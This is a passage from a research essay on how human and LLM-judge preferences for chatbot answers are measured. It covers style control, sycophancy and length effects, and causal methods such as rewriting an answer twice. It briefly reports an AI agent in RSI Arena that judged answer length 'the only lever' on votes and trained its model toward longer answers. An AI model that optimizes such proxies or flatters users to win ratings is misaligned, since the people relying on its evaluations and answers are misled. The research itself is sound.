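Regression cannot determine which attributes count as style, so researchers have to choose them. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, treats citations as a style variable, along with headings and bold text, but a doctor could reasonably think that citations make a medical answer better. *Copilot Arena* (2025) adjusts its ranking of coding models for the length of the suggested code and the delay before it appears, though the adjustment hardly changed which models were in the top, middle and bottom groups.

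### Concise and wordy versions of the same model

Style control builds on an earlier adjustment to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. They treat length as an unwanted mediator, since the model affects the length of the answer and that length affects the judge's preference.

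Researchers tested the adjustment by telling several models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. Without adjustment, the concise instruction lowered the score to 22.9% and the detailed one raised it to 64.3%. With adjustment, the scores were 41.9% and 51.6%, respectively.

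The adjustment removed nearly all of the gain from being wordy, but the concise version still lost 8 points. The adjustment may have been too weak for very short answers, or the concise answers may have left out something useful despite the instruction.

The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet have style control, so its ranking still reflected people's preference for longer answers. The improvement suggests that the LLM judge favoured length more than people did, not that people ignored it. With only 38 models to compare, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

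### How Arena uses style control now

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Arena publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style-control weights were fairly stable from April to July 2025.

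Style weights are less stable across tasks, so a weight estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and added two terms to the formula for them. One corrects for a tendency to choose the model on the left, and the other for a model's advantage when the earlier answers in the chat came from the same company. The correction for position is much easier to justify than the one for length, because which side of the screen an answer appears on can't affect its quality.

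### Flattery, substance and model strength

The largest recent analysis of this kind is *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) by Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that human judgments are worth collecting. Its 23,707 participants in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models about anything they like. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and ethics, and pick an overall winner.

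When people were asked to judge style and performance separately, their ratings did not separate the two very well. One common factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five ratings, so people mostly recorded a general impression of which model they preferred. At least one of the four specific ratings went against the overall choice in only about 17% of votes.

Prolific also had a language model score the conversations on fourteen attributes. Prolific then analysed 49,383 votes on 51 models and calculated how the odds of winning change when one model scores one standard deviation higher than the other on an attribute. The pooled odds ratios don't account for which models took part, while the within-model odds ratios come from a regression that also includes each model's strength.

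| Attribute | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Win rate implied by the within-model ratio if otherwise evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the person's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy (flattery and unearned praise) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Model identity can confound the pooled figures because it affects both how flattering an answer is and how likely it is to win. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time, regardless of tone, and gives the more flattering answer in 80% of comparisons. The more flattering answer then wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%), even though flattery doesn't affect the raters' choices. Including the models' strengths in the regression removes this apparent effect.

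Controlling for model strength removes about 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy, measured on the regression's logarithmic scale. Prolific attributes this part of the effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that seems backwards. If weak models flattered more, flattering answers would tend to lose, and the pooled odds ratio would be lower than the within-model one. In a simple regression, the pooled ratio can be higher only if the more flattering answers tend to come from stronger models.

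The within-model effect of flattery is small, but Prolific has some evidence that it isn't explained by substance. The scores for sycophancy and substance are almost uncorrelated (0.04), and the effect stays the same when the regression also includes substance. People also slightly disfavoured the more appropriately hedged answer, whose confidence better matched the evidence (odds ratio 0.91). Being engaging (1.23) and addressing the person's own situation (1.17) mattered more than flattery, even with substance included in the regression.

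Prolific then re-ranked the models after removing the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. A leaderboard shows only relative positions, so if every model becomes more flattering at the same rate, the ranking doesn't change. A developer who trains on the votes may still get a more flattering model.

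### What the scores can't settle

All these results depend on how well a language model can score substance and sycophancy. Random errors in the scores make an attribute look less important than it is. If sycophancy is harder to score than substance, the table understates the relative importance of sycophancy.

Random scoring errors also affect the within-model figures more. They largely cancel out in a model's average over thousands of conversations, but they are large compared with the differences between its individual conversations. Some of the drop from 1.33 to 1.12 could therefore come from imprecise scoring rather than confounding.

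Systematic errors are worse. If a language model scores confident answers as more helpful than they are, some of the effect of confidence would count as substance. If the model's input is the whole conversation, it may also score an answer as having achieved the goal because the person replied "perfect, thanks". The score will then predict the vote because it reflects the person's reaction, not the answer's substance.

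Prolific also tried to predict each choice from the conversation, using every attribute it could measure, and got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the method changed the result by less than half a point, and embeddings of the text did worse, at about 59%. Having a language model read both conversations and predict the winner directly changed accuracy by only about a point, even when the model also saw the participant's past reasoning.

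In another attempt, Prolific showed a language model people's choices and had it explain them. The explanations seemed sensible, such as that the winner named its sources or committed to a recommendation. Prolific turned these explanations into attributes and had the conversations scored on them without revealing the winner. Adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations were rationalisations that fitted only because the model had been shown the winner. This is a good reason to distrust any explanation of preferences that hasn't been tested blind.

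The choices left unpredicted at the 66% ceiling may depend on something nobody has measured, or people may choose differently if asked again. Prolific says it needs to repeat the same comparisons with the same people to find out. It also suggests that the ceiling is related to the 65% of variation that the common factor accounts for, but a share of variation and a share of correct predictions are different quantities, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

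A low ceiling also doesn't show that the estimated effects are wrong. In the example of 1,000 pairs, even someone with perfect knowledge of the only driver could predict just 70% of votes. But if people do respond to something unmeasured, it could confound the estimated effect of any attribute in the table.

### Where longer answers do win

Prolific concludes that length doesn't win. Two other analyses, both of which count tokens, found that it does.

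Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models from votes inside the company's own chat application. Occasionally, a user talking to one model sees its next answer beside a competing model's, with both names hidden, and chooses between them. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

These win rates reflect model strength as well as length, but length still had a positive weight in a regression that included strength, formatting and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

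Formatting and loading time also had positive weights, meaning that people favoured formatted answers and slower ones. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured confounder could be responsible. That confounder could be reasoning, which slows a model down and may improve its answer. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh, which would be unfair if the thinking had improved its answers. However, Claude models with extended thinking beat their ordinary versions only on harder prompts, which were uncommon, so reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

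*RSI Arena* is a smaller test from October 2026. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point. Visitors online and at COLM, a conference on language models, then compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that named a winner between answers of different length. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the shorter one to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

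The 72% is a pooled figure, and the three lowest-rated models often gave very short answers. Huang and colleagues therefore applied Arena's style control to a first round of 795 votes and a second round of 1,096 votes on retrained models. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which probably contain the true weights.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (-0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
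| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headings | -0.01 (-0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (-0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | -0.01 (-0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

In the first round, the weight for length could be zero, so much of the 72% may come from differences in strength and formatting. The second round gives clearer evidence that length itself is associated with winning. Arena's figure is compatible with both rounds. The weights for lists are well above Arena's.

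Between the rounds, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last. Its median answer length rose from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's own version of the model to 35 points below.

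Those ratings already include style control. If the adjustment had removed the whole effect of length and only length had changed, the gap should have stayed at 207 points. Sixty-one tokens are only a few sentences, so the longer answers probably contained things people needed. That would fit the second reading of the adjusted score, in which length reflects content. But the extra training may have improved the model in other ways, and the adjustment may be too weak for such large differences in length. Models could do well without longer answers. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer length from 519 to 305 tokens and stayed level with NVIDIA's.

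### Why the datasets might disagree

The age of the models can't explain why length helps answers win in some datasets but not in HUMAINE, since HUMAINE and *RSI Arena* both have results from 2026. The most likely explanation is that Prolific measured something other than token count. It reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. Two answers almost never have the same number of tokens, so if Prolific had simply counted tokens, an odds ratio this close to 1 would mean the wordier answer won nearly half the time. Most pairs must have counted as equally wordy. A coarse score from a language model could easily produce such ties, and Prolific describes its scores for surface features as proxies judged by a language model.

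A language model that scores verbosity may be measuring padding rather than length. If so, the results are compatible, and people prefer longer answers when these contain more content but don't reward padding. HUMAINE participants' comments also suggest this, since participants praised some models for being thorough and complained about walls of text from the same models.

The effect of length may also depend on the range of answers being compared. *RSI Arena* included models that often wrote only a sentence or two, and people had good reason to prefer something longer. Among models that all write full answers, extra length may affect preferences less.

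The task also differs. HUMAINE participants talk to both models and rate several aspects of the conversation, so they have to read long answers turn after turn. Most visitors to *RSI Arena* voted on a single question, so they had less reason to mark down a long answer. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same answers to people in both settings.

Finally, the voters differ in background: HUMAINE draws on the general population of two countries, while 89% of SEAL Showdown's users have been to college and their median age is 31. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) finds that tastes in Arena vary mainly over style, including verbosity, tone and formatting, so a different mix of voters could change the average weight for length. But Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in its participants'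 judgments, which makes it less likely that demographics alone could reverse the result.

Counting tokens in the HUMAINE conversations would show whether the disagreement is real, but Prolific doesn't release the conversations because it wants to prevent developers from tuning their models to its ranking. Even with the conversations, a token count could not show whether people respond to the extra length or the extra content. Separating the two requires versions of the same answer that differ only in length.

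## How can the effect of a single attribute be isolated?

To find out whether people respond to length itself, a researcher needs to know how the same people would have chosen if only the length had differed. Researchers can infer this from ordinary votes under some strong assumptions. Experiments can replace some of those assumptions, but text is hard to experiment on.

### The prompt and answers as a treatment

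Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data in the language of medical trials. The treatment is the prompt and both answers the person reads, and the outcome is the label. The data don't include the choices people would have made about pairs they never saw.

Three assumptions are enough to estimate how people would have chosen, on average, between answers they weren't shown. First, each label must be the person's choice for exactly the treatment on record. If slow loading sways people, two labels for the same text may belong to different treatments. Second, nothing unrecorded can affect both what people read and what they choose. Third, every prompt and pair of answers must have some chance of being shown. If all three hold, the people who saw a pair are a fair sample of everybody, so their votes estimate how everybody would vote.

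The second assumption easily fails when people write their own prompts, as the medical experts in the earlier example did. On the French government's site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), visitors use the suggested prompts for less than 6% of queries.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with HH-RLHF, where ordinary requests come with labels for helpfulness and provocative requests with labels for harmlessness. They used a version that also gives every pair an artificial label for the other goal. When the training data contained only the original combinations, all three of their reward models got just under 55% of the unfamiliar combinations right, such as which answer to a provocative request was more helpful, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as they mixed goals and prompt types in training.

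Assigning prompts to people at random removes this confounding. People would still differ in taste, but their tastes would no longer affect what they read. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard.

The third assumption cannot be met literally, since usually only one person judges a given pair. Describing each text by its attributes avoids this problem but requires two new assumptions. The list of attributes must include everything in the text that affects the choice, and every relevant combination of attributes must occur in the data. The list must also include attributes of the prompt, because a length that suits a story may be too long for a summary.

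Isolating the effect of one attribute is hard because 20 yes-or-no attributes can combine in more than a million ways. Style control needs less data because it assumes that each attribute adds the same amount to an answer's strength, whatever the other attributes are. Some combinations are also very rare, such as an informal answer to a professional question, which makes it hard to separate the effects of tone and topic.

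### Natural and isolated effects

It is hard to change one attribute of an answer without changing others. Shortening an answer usually removes content, and making it more confident may remove a useful warning.

Randomly assigning whole answers to readers stops their tastes from affecting what they read, but confident answers may still cite more sources than hedged ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. It measures what *TEXT-TRANSPORT* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) calls the natural effect. This is the average response to texts with the attribute minus the average response to texts without it, when everything else in the text varies as it usually does. The isolated effect is the difference the attribute makes when the rest of the text is the same in both groups.

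Suppose people rate answers out of ten. A confident tone adds 0.3 points and citing a source adds 1.0. Sources appear in 70% of confident answers and 30% of hedged ones. The isolated effect of confidence is 0.3. The natural effect is 0.3 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.0, or 0.7, because it also counts the points confident answers gain by citing sources more often.

The natural and isolated effects are both causal, but they result from different changes. If a company generates two answers and always shows the more confident one, it can expect the natural effect, because the more confident answer also tends to cite more sources. If it edits only the tone, it can expect the isolated effect. Telling the model to sound confident could produce either effect or something in between, depending on whether the model also cites more sources.

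*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) makes explicit that the isolated effect also depends on which texts it is averaged over. Suppose a numbered list raises the score of a recipe by 0.6 points and lowers the score of a condolence message by 0.4. The average effect of lists is 0.1 over equal numbers of each, but 0.5 over the answers that already have lists, if 90% of those are recipes. A researcher who reports "the effect of lists" therefore has to specify which texts the average covers.

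Sometimes the isolated effect of an attribute hardly makes sense. For example, optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what an optimistic text without positive emotion would be like. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* therefore studies natural effects instead.

### Showing one of two answers at random

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose a way to compare language models that yields an effect of the natural kind. Two models each answer a person's prompt. The system picks one answer at random and shows only that one to the person, who rates it. The system also records the attributes of the answer it didn't show. They suggest this design for long answers and long conversations, which are hard to rank side by side, but don't present results.

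Recording the unseen answer matters even though it can't affect the rating. In an invented example with 400 people, some are experts, who tend to get jargon from both models and also give higher ratings.

| Answers the two models wrote | People | Average rating when shown jargon | Average rating when shown plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have jargon | 100 | 8.0 | – |
| One has jargon | 200 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
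| Neither has jargon | 100 | – | 6.0 |
| All | 400 | 7.25 | 6.5 |

The middle row is the only one in which chance decided whether people saw jargon, and there the jargon answers did half a point worse. But comparing everyone who saw jargon with everyone who didn't makes jargon look 0.75 points better. Athey and colleagues therefore drop the pairs in which both answers have the attribute or neither does. The researcher only needs to know who could have seen either kind of answer, not who the experts are.

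The half point is the loss from always showing the jargon answer when the models have written one answer with jargon and one without. As Athey and colleagues point out about a similar case, this isn't the effect of adding jargon to an answer, since the two answers probably differ in other ways. If the system also records length, the researcher can use only pairs that differ in jargon and match in length. This controls for length, but not for anything the system didn't record. If jargon and length always differ together, there are no such pairs.

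The same idea extends to ordinary chat, because language models generate their words partly at random. Each answer is one of many the model could have produced, so a researcher can generate alternatives later from the same prompt, model version and settings. However, answers with and without an attribute such as jargon may not have been equally likely. If a prompt leads to jargon only a quarter of the time, people who saw jargon are underrepresented, so the analysis has to give each of their ratings a weight of four.

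In general, the multiplier is 1/P, where P is the probability of the kind of answer the person saw. To estimate the multiplier, the researcher generates new answers until that kind has appeared r times, then divides the number of answers generated by r. The result equals 1/P on average. With P = 1/4 and r = 5, this takes about 20 answers. Athey and colleagues leave out prompts that almost always lead to the same kind of answer, since chance had very little effect on which kind appeared.

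Strangers don't share a grading standard, which is why Arena asks people to choose between two answers instead of rating one. Randomly assigning which version each person sees spreads harsh and lenient raters evenly across the two groups, so differences in how strictly people rate add noise rather than bias. This design will probably need more people than side-by-side voting, but it is closer to ordinary use, where nobody sees a second answer. The two designs could give different results, because a difference in length that is obvious side by side may go unnoticed in a single answer. Randomizing whether an answer streams in or appears all at once can test the effect of delivery in the same way.

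### Adjusting for the rest of the text

To estimate an attribute's isolated effect from existing answers, a researcher has to compare answers that differ in that attribute but are otherwise alike. This requires a numerical description of the rest of the text. A short list of measurements will miss confounders. An embedding captures far more of the text, but it also captures the attribute itself.

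*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) uses two product reviews, "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!", to illustrate the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether positive wording leads readers to buy the product. The type of product is a confounder, because books and films may differ both in how people review them and in how often people buy them. An embedding of the review records the type of product, but it also records the words "loved" and "hated". As a result, positive and negative reviews have such different embeddings that no positive review has a comparable negative one.

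The better a text's numerical description predicts whether it has the attribute, the fewer comparable texts remain. The propensity score is the probability that a text has the attribute, given that description. If a text's score is between 0.1 and 0.9, even the best possible classifier has at least a 10% chance of getting it wrong. So if that classifier is wrong about only 1% of all texts, at most 10% of them can have scores in this range. More generally, if the classifier's error rate is R, the share of texts with scores between α and 1 − α is at most R/α.

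Neubrander and colleagues suggest deleting the words that define the attribute before computing the description. They tested this on artificial documents with a true effect of 0.5. With the full text, 99.98% of documents had scores outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, and a standard method that weights documents by their scores was off by 0.09 on average, hardly better than the 0.11 error with no adjustment. With the defining words deleted, only 1.7% of documents had scores outside that range, and the average error was below 0.01.

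Removing everything that predicts the attribute goes too far, because confounders also predict it, and this removes the information needed to adjust for them. The error went back to 0.11 after erasing all linear traces of the attribute from the description.

They also applied their method to 8,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to see whether hedged wording affects how promptly companies respond. Without adjustment, hedged complaints were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. A version of the method for language models, which hides the hedging words and their opposites, reduced this gap to 0.6 points, with a margin of error that easily included zero.

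Hiding words works best when a word list defines the attribute. For language model answers, it might work for hedging, emojis or headings. It won't work for accuracy, since no list of words distinguishes true statements from false ones.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) face the same trade-off with texts made for experiments. They strengthen one feature inside a language model, such as one related to civility, while it generates text. This tends to change other aspects of the text too. They want to adjust for those changes using embeddings of the texts, but the embeddings predict the strengthened feature almost perfectly. They therefore remove the part of each number in the embedding that the feature predicts.

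The remaining bias is provably at most 2Lδ, where δ limits how much the rest of the text still differs between the two groups after the adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome can respond to such differences. In the paper's simulations, the subtraction produced much less error than using the full embeddings.

This remedy looks a lot like the erasure that failed for Neubrander and colleagues. If a confounder is more common in one group, the subtraction removes that difference too. Feldman and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using the same starting texts in both groups. But they also calculated their simulated outcomes from the embeddings after subtraction, so such a confounder was unlikely to cause an error. Hiding the defining words seems safer where a list of them exists.

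Since no description is perfect, it helps to know how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues propose a robustness value for this purpose:

robustness value = |estimated effect| / (σν)

σ² is the average squared error when predicting people's responses from the attribute and the description. ν² is the average squared weight that the method gives to a text, which grows as comparable texts run out. A richer description tends to reduce σ and increase ν. The higher the robustness value, the more the omitted parts of the text would have to matter before they could reverse the sign of the effect.

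### Rewriting an answer twice

A researcher can have a language model write comparable answers instead of looking for them. The obvious method is to ask the model to change one attribute of an answer, then compare the result with the original. But language models usually make other changes too, such as fixing typos, tidying the formatting and smoothing the prose.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They developed the method to find out what reward models respond to. For an answer that has the attribute, it works as follows:

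1. A language model rewrites the answer to remove the attribute, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the result to restore the attribute.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites.
4. The researcher subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's, and averages this difference over many answers.

If the original lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The researcher always subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.

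Suppose a long answer scores 5.0, and a shorter but otherwise identical version would score 3.8. The true effect of length is then 1.2. But nobody can produce that shorter version, because every rewrite also polishes the prose, which adds 0.5 to the score.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, long | 5.0 |
| First rewrite, short and polished | 3.8 + 0.5 = 4.3 |
| Second rewrite, long and polished | 5.0 + 0.5 = 5.5 |

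Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 5.0 − 4.3 = 0.7, which is too low because only the short version was polished. Comparing the two rewrites gives 5.5 − 4.3 = 1.2, the true effect.

If the original had been the short version, a single rewrite would have given 5.5 − 3.8 = 1.7, which is too high by the same amount. With equal numbers of long and short originals, the two errors would cancel and one rewrite would be enough, unless one group needed more polishing than the other.

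Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimating how much beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's scores, which should be hardly at all. The more typos they added, the more an opening vowel appeared to lower the score, both when they compared average scores and when they used a single rewrite. With two rewrites, the estimate stayed near zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after each rewrite, because the first rewrite had already fixed the typos.

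Rewriting an answer twice can also cancel larger side effects. In another test, the original answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make this answer more positive, the language model explained the service instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite made the tone negative again but kept the explanation, and scored 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have attributed 0.031 points to positive tone, although most of that gain came from answering the question. Comparing the two rewrites attributes only 0.014 points to tone.

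### When the side effects don't cancel

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that these change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the attribute. In the example above, suppose that lengthening an answer also adds an invented anecdote that raises its score by 0.4. The second rewrite then scores 5.9, and the estimated effect of length is 1.6. If instead polish adds 0.5 to a short answer but 0.8 to a long one, the estimate is 5.8 − 4.3 = 1.5. The second rewrite must also not add extra polish, or the longer version will again score too high.

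Some of the rewrites that Reber and colleagues publish seem to break the first assumption. One answer listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares people for. To make the tone negative, the language model wrote that the degree was "unable" to do these things, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored both the positive tone and the original claim, and the score rose to 0.109. Because the negative version changed the facts as well as the tone, comparing the two rewrites attributes the effect of both changes to tone.

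Other attributes don't suit the text at all. To make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, the language model rewrote it to ask whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to catch such cases and avoid datasets where the attribute isn't well defined. They acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

In the leading reward models tested, length had a much smaller effect when measured with two rewrites than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. This suggests that the supposed bias of reward models towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Even the smaller effect isn't purely due to word count. When the language model lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, for example, it also explained an item that the original had only named.

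*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting to check explanations of a reward model's scores. A language model is given two answers and proposes a behaviour that may have earned one of them the higher score. The researchers then add that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. Rewriting can also polish an answer, which could raise the lower score but would work against a fall in the higher one, so requiring both changes gives some protection against side effects.

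GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such checks passed 38% to 48% of the time. Most explanations of a score, though plausible, therefore failed when someone changed the behaviour they named.

### Using rewrites with people

A reward model scores each version of an answer independently, but a person who has read the long version already knows what the short one will say. To address this, researchers can show people both rewrites side by side and ask them to choose, or randomly assign each person one rewrite to rate and compare the ratings. Reber and colleagues note that their results extend to relative preferences between two answers, the kind people express in a side-by-side choice.

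The correction would also matter for votes. If the scores in the worked example were Bradley-Terry strengths, people would choose the long rewrite over the short one 77% of the time, but the original over the short rewrite only 67% of the time. A researcher who rewrote the answer only once, and so compared the short rewrite with the original, would underestimate people's preference for length by ten percentage points.

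Cost is a bigger obstacle with human judges than with a reward model. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, and a reward model can score them all. Measuring a single win rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 human votes, and each attribute requires its own pairs.

The method also assumes that people value polish as much in long answers as in short ones. Researchers can check this by having people compare originals with their second rewrites, which match the originals on the attribute but are more polished. If the polished version wins by a similar margin for long and short answers, the assumption is plausible. Someone also has to check that the facts are the same in both versions, since a reader may not notice that a rewrite has made an answer false.

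Finally, researchers have to decide who judges the pairs. Assigning pairs to strangers at random keeps people's interests from affecting which ones they read, but a stranger has no use for the answer and may judge it differently from the person who asked. Researchers can instead have the people who wrote the prompts judge the pairs, by rewriting answers while those people wait and choosing at random which attribute to change. The results then apply to the kinds of people who ask those questions. Most experiments on length, style and agreement with the user have had to compromise in some way.

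## Do people choose differently when only length, style or agreement changes?

Few researchers have changed a single attribute of an answer and asked people to choose between the versions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, structure (lists and similar formatting), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user and echoing their language). They gave the same pairs to reward models and LLM judges, so we can compare how people and models respond to the same change.

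### Five rewritten attributes

To test length, structure and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the attribute, then rewrote that version to remove it. As in *RATE*, the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other. The rewrites form a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one answer made to differ in a single attribute.

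Three people judged each pair. They could pick either version or call a tie, and had to write a short justification. Most of the judges were online workers in the US and UK, with 300 recruited per attribute. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs.

| Attribute added | Majority of people chose the version with it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
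| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people |

People clearly liked structure and disliked padding and jargon. The result for sycophancy is less informative because only 85 of those pairs produced a clear majority, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The small preference for flattery in the HUMAINE data, equivalent to winning 53% of votes, would fall well within that margin.

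Majority votes also make preferences look stronger than they are. If each person picks the structured version with probability 0.8, at least two out of three will do so with probability 3(0.8)² − 2(0.8)³, or about 0.90. We would therefore expect the 90% result for structure if about 80% of individual votes favoured it. By the same formula, the longer version would get about 39% of individual votes.

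Individual judges agreed about length and sycophancy no more than they would have by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The average was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

### How a correlate becomes a driver

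The four reward models were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, although most people preferred the shorter one. They also scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time, much more often than the human judges chose it. Three LLM judges favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

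If changing only an answer's length raises its reward, length affects the reward model's scores. This can happen even if length never influenced the human choices the model was trained on. People may have picked longer answers for their content, and the model can learn to reward length because it predicts their labels.

The original labels can be misleading about whether people like jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. But when GPT-4o added jargon to an existing answer, people preferred the version without it in about four pairs out of five. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise or detail that people want. The training labels gave the reward models little reason to penalise jargon, and the models showed almost no preference for or against it.

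The training sample doesn't explain the whole gap, because the correlation of length and vagueness with human choices was about the same there as in the rewritten pairs. The reward models must have learned to prefer longer and vaguer answers from something other than a simple imbalance in the labels.

Further training can reduce these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on new pairs in which the answer with added length, jargon or vagueness was always labeled as the rejected one. The models then chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and the version with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5%. Their average score on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%.

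Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half the pairs for vagueness and jargon, about 41% for sycophancy and about 15% for structure. These figures are harder to interpret than the choice rates in the table. If people split evenly on sycophancy because they barely care, even an unbiased reward model will disagree with them about half the time. Two judges who each favour structure in 89.5% of pairs will disagree on only about 19% of them, even if they choose independently. The low figure for structure therefore mostly reflects a shared general preference, and doesn't show that the models can predict when people want a list.

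### What else the rewrites changed

When changing an answer's length, GPT-4o had instructions to change nothing else, but in a published example it also added information and made the text much harder to read. It turned a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into a long one that mentions jogging, cycling, a daily duration and cortisol levels. People who reject such an answer may dislike the prose rather than the length.

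The instructions for vagueness asked for broader coverage with less detail, so the vaguer answers differed in content as well as style. In one example, the vaguer answer also uses labelled points, while the more specific one uses paragraphs. The researchers who judged these pairs knew what the experiment was about, so they may have been quicker than ordinary users to spot and reject vagueness.

The published prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since a 90% preference would be hard to explain if both versions had kept their lists. But anyone who repeats the experiment should check this.

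People probably noticed the formatting, because the task instructions told them to pay close attention to it. They also judged answers to other people's questions, which may matter most for jargon.

Even without confounding, the effect of structure would look smaller in ordinary votes than in a controlled comparison, because ordinary answers also differ in substance. Suppose structure adds 1.39 points of Bradley-Terry strength, enough to win 80% of votes between otherwise equal answers. Suppose also that the answers differ in substance by 2 points, and that the structured answer has the better substance in half the pairs. It will win 97% of the votes when its substance is better and 35% when it is worse, or 66% overall. In the Skywork sample, structured answers won 65.5% of the time against unstructured ones. This happens to be close to the hypothetical 66%, but confounders could also have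 affected the Skywork figure.

### Longer answers with room for more content

An effect can also change direction when the answers differ in substance. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write the answers at three levels of quality, which differed in depth, precision and completeness, among other things. The lawyers picked the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so they could have been responding to its quality or its length.

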